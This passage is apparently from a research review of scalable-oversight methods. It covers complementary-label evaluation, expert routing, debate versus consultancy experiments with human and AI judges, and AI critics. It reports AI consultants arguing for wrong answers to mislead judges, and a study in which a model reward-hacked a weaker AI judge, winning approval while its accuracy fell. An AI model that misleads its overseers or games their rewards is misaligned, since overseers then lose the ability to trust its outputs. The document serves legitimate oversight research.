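If every specialist is reliable, a developer could also use the specialists' time more efficiently by sending each question to the specialist for the option that the AI system chose, who would say whether it is right. Each consultation would then settle one item, and 400 of them would reduce the standard deviation to 1.8 points. With random routing, however, a developer can collect the labels once and reuse them for every later system, and the specialists don't know which answer the system favours.

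### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from the datasets' answer keys instead of asking real doctors or financial analysts, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. The experiments therefore test the statistics, but not whether real specialists can supply the labels.

Yin and colleagues began with standard exam questions for AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano correctly answered 78.0 per cent of 9,795 ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0 per cent over three runs, but their standard deviation between runs was 12.5 points. Adding 2,700 complementary labels to 300 ordinary ones reduced the standard deviation within a run from 2.4 to 1.8 points. Across five test settings, the combined estimate was off by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone.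 On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined estimate was off by 5.6 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary labels.

The options in such exams, like ten possible numerical answers to a physics problem, rarely correspond to professions. Yin and colleagues therefore added two classification tasks whose options resemble fields. In one, the model identified a Japanese company's industry from its financial report. In the other, it sorted summaries of medical papers into five groups of conditions. The table gives the estimated accuracy in per cent, with the average standard deviation within a run.

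| Task | Options | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 496 financial reports | 16 | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| 3,269 financial reports | 16 | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 5 | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

With 496 reports, the roughly 465 complementary labels are of little use on their own, because the standard deviation is nearly as large as the accuracy. Adding them to the 31 or so ordinary labels hardly improves the estimate. The method works much better on the medical abstracts, which have fewer options and far more data.

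Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve AI agents. Two programs, ADAS and AFlow, automatically search for better ways to organise a language model's work. One design they found lists the medical principles in an abstract, then uses the list to classify it. The programs normally score each design by its accuracy on questions with known answers, but Yin and colleagues scored the designs with complementary labels on 120 questions, or 88 for GPQA. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, multiple-choice mathematics and the medical abstracts. Some of this gain may come from the automatic search, which was not used to build the hand-designed agents.

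The agent results also depended on which score the search used. With ADAS, using the corrected estimate instead of the raw share q raised accuracy on the medical abstracts from 61.6 to 67.8 per cent, but lowered it on GPQA from 47.2 to 42.4 per cent. Yin and colleagues reported the better version in each case. They attribute the difference to the correction's tendency to magnify noise, but the correction magnifies real differences just as much, and with the same labels it ranks designs in the same order as the raw share. The gaps may instead come from how the search programs use the size of a score, or from chance differences between runs.

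### Biased choices and mistaken specialists

The estimate is correct only if the wrong option each specialist rules out is selected at random. Suppose a system is right on 85 per cent of four-option questions and, whenever it is wrong, picks the most tempting wrong option. If specialists choose which option to rule out and always choose an obviously wrong one, q is 100 per cent and so is the estimated accuracy. If they always choose the most tempting wrong one, q is 85 per cent and the estimate falls to 55 per cent.

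People do have such preferences. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to choose a wrong label for each of a set of everyday images from four random candidates. The workers favoured familiar labels such as "airplane" and "pizza" over "cardigan" and "alp". Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning the option at random. A developer could reintroduce it by skipping whichever specialists are busy.

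Random routing does not protect against labelling mistakes. In the four datasets that Wang and colleagues collected, between 2.8 and 5.2 per cent of the complementary labels ruled out the right answer. If a share e of complementary labels are wrong in this way, independently of the system's own errors, the accuracy estimate is too low by e(KA − 1) on average, where K is the number of options and A is the system's true accuracy. With 5 per cent of labels wrong, a system with 85 per cent accuracy would be estimated, on average, at 73 per cent on four-option questions and only 22 per cent on 16-option questions.

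Specialists may also make mistakes on the same items as the AI system, for instance because a symptom misleads both. If all their mistakes are of this kind, the estimate is too high, at 90 per cent instead of 85. This error is more dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure, and that their fields may overlap. They point to existing techniques for learning from biased, noisy or multiple complementary labels, but did not test them in their framework. If a developer knows the specialists' error rate, a simple correction removes the average error in the independent case. But with 16 options and a 5 per cent error rate, the correction multiplies random error by five. Measuring the error rate also requires questions with known answers, which the method is supposed to replace.

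Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such techniques may not be enough. They trained image classifiers on complementary labels with several methods, and the best reached 38 per cent accuracy on a ten-class task, compared with 64 per cent when the labels were error-free and randomly chosen. Mistaken labels explained most of the gap, and a method designed to tolerate them reached only 20 per cent. Training a classifier is harder than estimating one accuracy figure, though, and the workers who labelled the images earned three cents for every ten. Specialists might be more careful, but their questions are also much harder, and later sections describe how often they err and disagree.

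### Faults that fall between fields

The method needs a specialist for every option. Yin and colleagues used the medical abstracts because they knew of no public medical benchmark in which each option corresponds to a specialty. The dataset comes from *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification* (Schopf, Braun and Matthes, 2022). Its largest category, "general pathological conditions", contains 4,805 of the 14,438 abstracts. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) describes this category as covering nonspecific states such as fever and fatigue and overlapping with the other four. No single specialty covers it, so even this scheme would need a generalist, most naturally a general physician, for a third of the abstracts.

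Some faults arise only from a combination of fields. Two drugs may each suit the condition they treat but be dangerous together. A cardiologist and a psychiatrist who each check their own prescription can both truthfully report no problem. The random procedure asks only one specialist about each question, so the developer would not learn that every specialist would have reported no problem. Adding an option for interactions helps only if someone is qualified to judge them.

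Yin and colleagues suggest software debugging as a practical use, where engineers would report that a bug does not come from their component. Large cloud services already do something similar. In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) give each engineering team an automated gatekeeper that decides whether an incident belongs to that team. Sending an incident to the wrong team can make diagnosis take ten times as long. The physical-network team's gatekeeper shortened the time to resolve 65 per cent of the misrouted incidents in their data.

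Even with such systems, some faults do not fall within one team's area. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 14.3 per cent of incidents detected by people moved from one team to another, and that some needed several teams. An outage continues until someone finds the cause, but a medical answer with a fault between two specialties may pass review unnoticed.

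Many outputs also cannot be reduced to a list of options. A legal memo can be wrong in many ways that do not divide neatly among professions. Yin and colleagues argue that some open-ended problems, such as debugging, can be put in multiple-choice form, but accept that complementary labels may be undefined for others. They distinguish their method from task decomposition because it divides the expertise rather than the task. However, the method still requires possible answers that can be divided by field.

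### Routing each output to a suitable expert

A developer who knows something about each specialist's strengths can use that knowledge to assign tasks. "Learning to defer" methods train a system to decide when to consult an expert and which one to ask. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) found, in tests that included real human annotations, that matching tasks to expertise within limits on each agent's workload beat assignment that ignored the content of the task. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) grouped people's image labels into three simulated experts and added errors outside each one's speciality. Its algorithm learned to send images to the more suitable experts.

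A larger pool of specialists can make the routing harder to learn. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trained an image classifier that could defer to simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 85 per cent of the time on five breeds and 75 per cent on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Adding experts for new breeds increased the pool's combined knowledge but made the whole system less accurate.

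The cause was a common training method that treats each expert as one more possible answer. Suppose the classifier should give its leading answer a probability of 60 per cent and the runner-up 30 per cent. With ten experts who are each right 75 per cent of the time, the method shrinks these targets to about 7 and 3.5 per cent, which makes the two answers harder to tell apart. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by crediting, for each training example, only the expert the system rated highest among those who answered correctly.

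Specialists' limited time also affects when to consult them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a queue in which a language model's uncertain answers wait for human experts. The best policy refers an answer when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of review, including the delay to later cases. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review and there is no delay, the system should refer any answer with less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. If delays triple the cost of a review, the threshold drops to 70 per cent.

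The system has to estimate how accurate its own answers are, but it gets feedback only on the answers that experts review. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of question, it may stop referring those questions and so never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use the lowest plausible estimate of its accuracy until it has enough reviewed cases. Like Yin and colleagues, they assume that the experts are always right.

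Routing has so far gained little when the people involved are fallible. In their study of online raters, Shi and colleagues also tested ways of choosing between the raters' verdict and an AI model's. A perfect choice on every item would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 per cent to 78.0 per cent. They took the best routing rule for each of 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. On average, these rules were 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever of the two sources was more accurate overall.

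## Experiments with non-expert judges in debates

Early tests of debate with human judges included an informal trial that Irving and Askell described in 2019 and experiments that led Barnes to describe obfuscated arguments in 2020. Since 2022, several experiments have tested whether debate makes judges more accurate. Many of these used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. Careful readers of a text can usually answer its questions, but judges who have not read it must rely on the debaters.

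### Debates about a hidden story

The first results with QuALITY were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text saw both arguments and picked an answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short extracts that people had selected from the text did. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments. The judges in these experiments could skim the text under a time limit, so the debaters had only a small advantage over them.

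In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge completely. Two people who had the story debated, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

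The judges competed for the best average score. The score for one debate was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped at 80 per cent after two extra rounds scored −0.42 if the favoured answer was right and −2.42 if it was wrong. This rule encourages judges to report their real confidence and to stop when another round is unlikely to teach them much.

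For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single consultant is randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The judge questions the consultant without knowing which it is, then chooses an answer. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one system tries to convince a person who cannot check its claims.

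Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, a gap that would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never extracted the key evidence, which an opposing debater would have had good reason to quote. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team started collecting debates in February 2023 and devised consultancy only in June.

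The judges were non-experts only in that they had not read the story. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were on the university's debating team. They were probably better at judging than most people a developer would hire.

Even in this group, some judges did much better than others. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. No judge had read the story, so domain knowledge cannot easily explain the difference, which suggests that judging ability matters. Some of the difference may be luck, because a judge of average accuracy has about a 4 per cent chance of getting 18 verdicts in a row right.

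Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In 38 per cent of the debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 33 per cent they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, which left the debaters no chance to answer the reasoning behind the verdict. Training could probably reduce both kinds of mistake without teaching the judge anything about the subject.

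### AI systems as debaters

Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78 per cent of the debates and 80 per cent of the consultancies. GPT-4 quoted the story much less than people did, and it was bad at lying. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges chose the right answer 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 74 per cent when it argued for the right one.

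Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate clearly helped human judges when a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote the arguments. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. Debate therefore brought them close to the score of about 89 per cent that people reach on questions of this kind when they can read the whole text, although Khan and colleagues expected the true ceiling for their selection to be higher.

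Khan and colleagues also chose their judges without an answer key. They trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how much the trainees agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. A developer could do the same in a field where nobody knows the right answers, but this would also favour judges who share the same misconceptions.

Letting judges question the debaters did not improve the judges' accuracy. This is surprising, given Irving and Askell's anecdote about a layperson who misunderstood the topic of a debate until the format allowed questions. A story in plain English may leave less room for such misunderstandings than theoretical computer science does.

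Debate seems to work better, and consultancy worse, when the debaters and consultants are more skilful. When people replaced GPT-4 in these roles in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose from 78 to 84 per cent in debates and fell from 80 to 74 per cent in consultancies. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with an AI judge when they made the debaters and consultants more persuasive. If the pattern holds for human judges in other subjects, a generalist who relies on a single AI adviser will become easier to mislead as the adviser improves, unless a second system argues the other side.

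### What a hidden text leaves out

Experiments that hide a text from the judge use access to that text as a stand-in for expertise. This is convenient because anyone can become the expert by reading a story, and the researchers control exactly who knows what. But having read a text differs from real expertise in ways that probably make the judge's work easier.

The debaters can quote the hidden passage to the judge, and software can confirm that the quotation is accurate, but a cardiologist cannot quote years of training in the same way. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story. They add that a stronger model may have knowledge absorbed in training ("parametric knowledge") that is not easy to cite or verify.

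The judge can also understand quotations from a story. If the dispute is about why a character left a spaceship, the relevant sentence is in ordinary English and concerns ordinary motives. But a layperson may have no idea what follows from an accurate sentence in a pharmacology paper.

Finally, judges have no misconceptions about a story they have never heard of. In 91 per cent of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. But people have prior beliefs about medicine, law and economics, and some are wrong.

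The judges in these experiments have the background to interpret the evidence and lack only the evidence. They therefore resemble a doctor who has not yet seen the patient's file as much as they resemble a generalist working outside their field.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Google DeepMind researchers used AI models as judges to compare debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine sets of questions. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest. Judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics, logic and college-level exam questions, debate gave the judges little or no advantage. The judge that was the same model as the debaters became less accurate after reading a debate.

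*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result, again with an AI judge. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with a single consultant. With two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, it came close to its accuracy in full debates, about 77 per cent. Either the debaters refuted each other poorly or the judge did not benefit from the refutations. Either way, most of the gain came from seeing the evidence for each side, which fits the early finding that selected extracts helped people when arguments did not.

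This makes it risky to assume that the hidden-story results apply to generalists. If debate helps mainly by giving judges evidence, its value to a generalist depends on whether the generalist can interpret that evidence.

### How informative consultancy is as a baseline

Debate can look good in these comparisons because consultancy is a poor baseline. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, whereas a useful AI assistant is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Sudhir and colleagues have criticised consultancy as a benchmark for this or similar reasons, and proposed instead measuring how strongly a method rewards an AI system for telling the truth.

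The Google DeepMind team therefore also tried open consultancy, in which the AI consultant argues for the answer it considers right. On the text-only questions with no hidden text, the consultant chose correctly 84 per cent of the time. The AI judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more wrong answers but also accepted fewer right ones.

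Overall accuracy on these questions was about the same in both formats for the strongest judge, and lower in debate for weaker judges. However, average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, because an overseer who accepts everything from a usually correct system will score well and catch no mistakes. Good oversight depends more on how often judges reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

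### Judges with beliefs of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. They chose 68 people from 650 candidates, so that half held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim over three rounds with access to reference sources, or a single copy acted as a consultant.

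Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. The final difference of about 10 percentage points is statistically significant and about the same size as in the hidden-story experiments, but accuracy with debate improved much less from its starting point.

A broadly correct view of the subject helped judges little with specific claims. Before any debate, the mainstream group was right about 64 per cent of the time and the sceptical group about 61 per cent. A sound general picture of medicine may likewise give an educated generalist little help in judging a specific claim about a drug.

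Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. The groups differed mainly in their response to consultancy, which lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by about 7.5 points and raised that of sceptics by 5. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among sceptics.

A single consultant could easily talk judges out of a correct answer. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49 per cent of the time. Among mainstream judges, the share was below 40 per cent. These are percentages of sessions, which are not independent because 68 judges completed 896 sessions between them.

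### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues studied the setting closest to a generalist's actual work. They recruited people online to judge debates about ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued from what they had learned in training rather than from a hidden text. Each debate had three rounds of up to 100 words each, and there was no tool to verify quotations. The researchers used 507 human judgements across all their experiments, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

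In one example, judges had to decide what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater argued that the country banned them and so restricted an existing market. The other argued that the government funded exploratory research, then concluded that the flights were not viable. Judges chose an answer before reading the debate and again afterward.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

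The rise in accuracy with debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement. Their final accuracy of 57.6 per cent, in a group of 92, is not clearly better than guessing. The final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time in groups of this size.

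Other participants in the study read debates before discussing them in groups. Including their answers from before the discussion brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. The final accuracy is clearly better than guessing, and a gain of 10 points is probably a more realistic estimate than 16.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after each kind of exchange. For the hidden-story experiments, the first figure is the accuracy of judges without help, or the accuracy expected from guessing.

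| Judges' task and debaters | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human debaters (2023) | about 50 → 74 | about 50 → 84 |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 (2023) | about 50 → 80 | about 50 → 78 |
| Hidden story, GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o (2025) | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| Unfamiliar technologies, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

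Final accuracy with debate is much lower in the last two experiments, which hid no text and dealt with real subjects, even though the debaters were newer models. The experiments also differ in many other ways. For instance, the judges of the hidden stories were debaters or people who had passed a selection process, while Carro and colleagues' judges received no training. Still, there is no evidence yet that debate lets an ordinary person judge claims about an unfamiliar technical field with close to 85 per cent accuracy.

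Modest accuracy can still be useful for training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges who are right 58.6 per cent of the time produce a score gap of about 0.35 in favour of the right answer. This trains the system weakly towards right answers, but only if the judges' errors do not cluster in particular fields. The same accuracy would be far too low for approving individual outputs.

### Several judges instead of one

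Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three from judges who had separately read the same debate. The members never met, and the researchers combined their votes afterwards. The majority vote was right in 43.1 per cent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

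The jury theorem predicts about the same result. If three independent judges are each right 58.6 per cent of the time, a majority of them is right 63 per cent of the time. Weighting by confidence raised the number of correct groups only from 45 to 47 out of 72, so its extra benefit is uncertain.

The groups' prior beliefs made more difference than the voting method. Before the debate, the researchers asked everyone a general question about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. With confidence-weighted voting, groups were right 86 per cent of the time after the debate if most members had answered that question correctly, but only 44 per cent of the time if most had answered it wrongly. The debate had still raised the accuracy of the second set of groups by 25 points. A developer assembling a jury of generalists would therefore want to know whether most of them share a basic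 misconception about the field.

In another condition, groups of judges discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes after reading it. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before and 62.2 per cent after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 per cent. On this evidence, counting separate votes is no less accurate than having judges confer, and it is cheaper.

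### Whether judges know when they are right

A generalist could decide the cases they feel sure about and refer the others to a specialist. This works only if the generalist's confidence tracks accuracy, as it did fairly well in Khan and colleagues' debates. Verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence covered 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right.

Judges' confidence predicted accuracy less well for the unfamiliar technologies. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 61.3 per cent for all the verdicts they analysed to 75.0 per cent for those with at least 85 per cent confidence. Only 28 per cent of the verdicts met that threshold. A developer who accepted only those verdicts would refer nearly three-quarters of the cases to specialists, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

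Advice from a single AI system, known as consultancy, made people more confident but not more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 per cent while accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering "50 per cent".

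### When a critic helps an AI judge

Two studies from 2026 used AI models as judges, so they provide only indirect evidence about people, but they suggest what a human judge may need to benefit from an opposing argument.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems. A second model, the critic, assessed each solution and argued for or against it accordingly. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rebuttals added nothing.

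In all three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims against the problem. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to treat the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were absent together, the experiment cannot show whether either alone would be enough.

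If people need the same conditions, generalists and specialists would face different difficulties. A generalist will often know less than the critic and so has much to gain, but may be unable to check the critic's claims. A specialist can check them but gains little from a critic who is no better than they are. Debate would then help most when the critic can point to something a non-specialist can verify, such as an input that makes a program fail.

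The other study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI system on the judge's verdicts. None of the experiments with human judges described above trained the debaters this way. A Google DeepMind team gave a model mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of right answers fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system learns to earn the reward without doing the task.

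When the team also trained the same model to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer. The share of right answers peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded answers that matched the answer key. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated for this.

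Human judges might face the same pressure. If so, a test before training would overstate how accurate a generalist will be later, and a developer would have to keep measuring the judges' accuracy during training.

### Whether judging carries over between topics

Carro and colleagues ran one experiment on transfer. Judges answered a question about one part of a topic, read a debate about it, and then answered a question about another part of the same topic. For example, after the debate about supersonic flight policy, judges had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

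Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second. With 89 judges, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 49 to 67 per cent, so this does not establish an improvement. The two questions also differed, and the second may have been easier. Carro and colleagues note that final accuracy was almost the same when the debate and the final question covered the same point, and they take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the data are also compatible with a difference of more than 13 points in either direction between the two conditions.

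The experiment tests whether domain knowledge gained from a debate helps a judge answer a closely related question, so even a significant result would not have shown that judging ability carries over from one field to another. The debaters had to argue in line with a general position, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had or had not existed. A judge who learned from the debate that Concorde flew passengers could use that fact to answer the question about the accident.

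Experiments with AI judges offer some slight evidence of a general ability to judge. Across the Google DeepMind team's nine question sets, models that were more capable overall tended to be better judges on every type of task. However, those models also know more about nearly every subject, so broader knowledge could explain the pattern as easily as better judgement. People are different, since an excellent lawyer may know almost no chemistry.

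Searches of the preprint literature found no study in which specialists and laypeople judged the same debates. None of the human experiments described here measured one person's accuracy across unrelated fields. Khan and colleagues' judges each assessed dozens of questions, all about stories, and Rahman and colleagues' judges saw only claims about COVID-19.

A single experiment could address both gaps. Doctors and lawyers could judge the same medical and legal debates, with known answers in both fields. Suppose the doctors were right in 85 per cent of the medical debates and 70 per cent of the legal ones, while the lawyers were right in 70 per cent of the medical debates and 85 per cent of the legal ones. Domain knowledge would then add about 15 percentage points to a judge's accuracy. If the doctors who did best on the medical debates also did best on the legal ones, and the same was true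 of the lawyers, that would be evidence that judging ability carries over between fields, as Irving and Askell's idea of "superjudges" requires.

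## Experiments on critique and task decomposition

Reviewers can also get help from an AI system that points out possible flaws in an answer, or from a procedure that splits the answer into parts small enough to check. The earliest experiments on both methods used much weaker models than today's, and their results looked encouraging for non-experts. Later work gives reasons to doubt some of those results.

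### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Paid participants answered four-option questions with the help of an AI chat assistant that was often wrong. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions at school, university and professional level. The other answered questions about QuALITY stories in five minutes each, too little time to read the story. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

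| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four assisted people | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

These results come from only four people per task, who each answered 100 questions with the assistant and 100 without. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group for scoring too well without the assistant (84 and 89 per cent). This kept the experiment to non-experts, but it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

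The exam questions covered many unrelated subjects, so the participants were doing roughly what a generalist overseer does. They learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option in a separate conversation to see whether the replies were consistent, but this did not help when the assistant made the same mistake every time. For example, on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment, the assistant rejected the right answer, authoritarian leadership, and recommended democratic leadership in separate conversations, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

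Participants also became too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent with the assistant. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 84 of the 100 questions, but was right on only 81 per cent of those.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they did not question the assistant. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so these results do not mean that questioning does harm. But they fit a simple explanation for much of the improvement, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest.

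A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could account for the whole gain. A person who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others is right k + (1 − k)/4 of the time. Unaided accuracy of 57.2 per cent therefore implies that k is about 43 per cent. If the person accepts the assistant's answer to the remaining questions, and the assistant is right on 57.2 per cent of them, total accuracy is

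0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76,

which is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The assistant may have been less accurate on the questions people did not know, in which case their questioning did contribute something. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, somewhat below the observed 76.8. There, participants could ask the assistant for a quotation and then search the story for it, so they had a way to check an answer they did not already know.

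A reviewer who follows this strategy catches mistakes only on questions they could have answered anyway. The benefit also shrinks as models improve. If the assistant were right on 95 per cent of the questions, the same person would reach at most 97 per cent, even if they were never wrong about what they thought they knew.

### Research that confirms the first answer

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether non-experts could correct an AI system's answers if they had more time and internet access. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes on online research, and gave a final probability. The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was usually but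 not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

GPT-4 answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74 per cent correctly without the research guidance and 73 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have done at least as well without spending about 16 hours on research.

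Even when GPT-4 was wrong, participants' confidence in its answer rose after they read it and rose again after they did their research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they could partly tell them apart, but not well enough to improve on GPT-4's accuracy.

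The research guidance may have failed because it was often unhelpful. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged only 39 per cent of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. Non-experts have difficulty telling which suggestions those are.

This experiment comes closer than most to a generalist's work, because the same people judged questions in several specialised fields. There was no sign that some of them were much better judges than others. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points, no more than the 6 or so points that chance alone would produce if everyone had a 74 per cent chance of getting each question right. People with legal or medical experience did not do significantly better overall. However, the analysis measured the effect of legal experience across all the questions, including those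 on surgery, so it cannot show whether lawyers were better at judging legal questions.

In an earlier experiment with a similar result, the same team gave 192 people free use of an older model, GPT-3.5, to answer questions in the same fields. They were right 69 per cent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 per cent. Showing people a short AI-written argument for each option raised their accuracy to 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method made human judges more accurate than open consultancy with a frontier model did.

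### Critics that look for flaws

A critic lists possible flaws and leaves the reviewer to decide whether each one is real, whereas an assistant that recommends an answer gives the reviewer something to defer to. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI team trained a model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a writer had planted and tried to hide.

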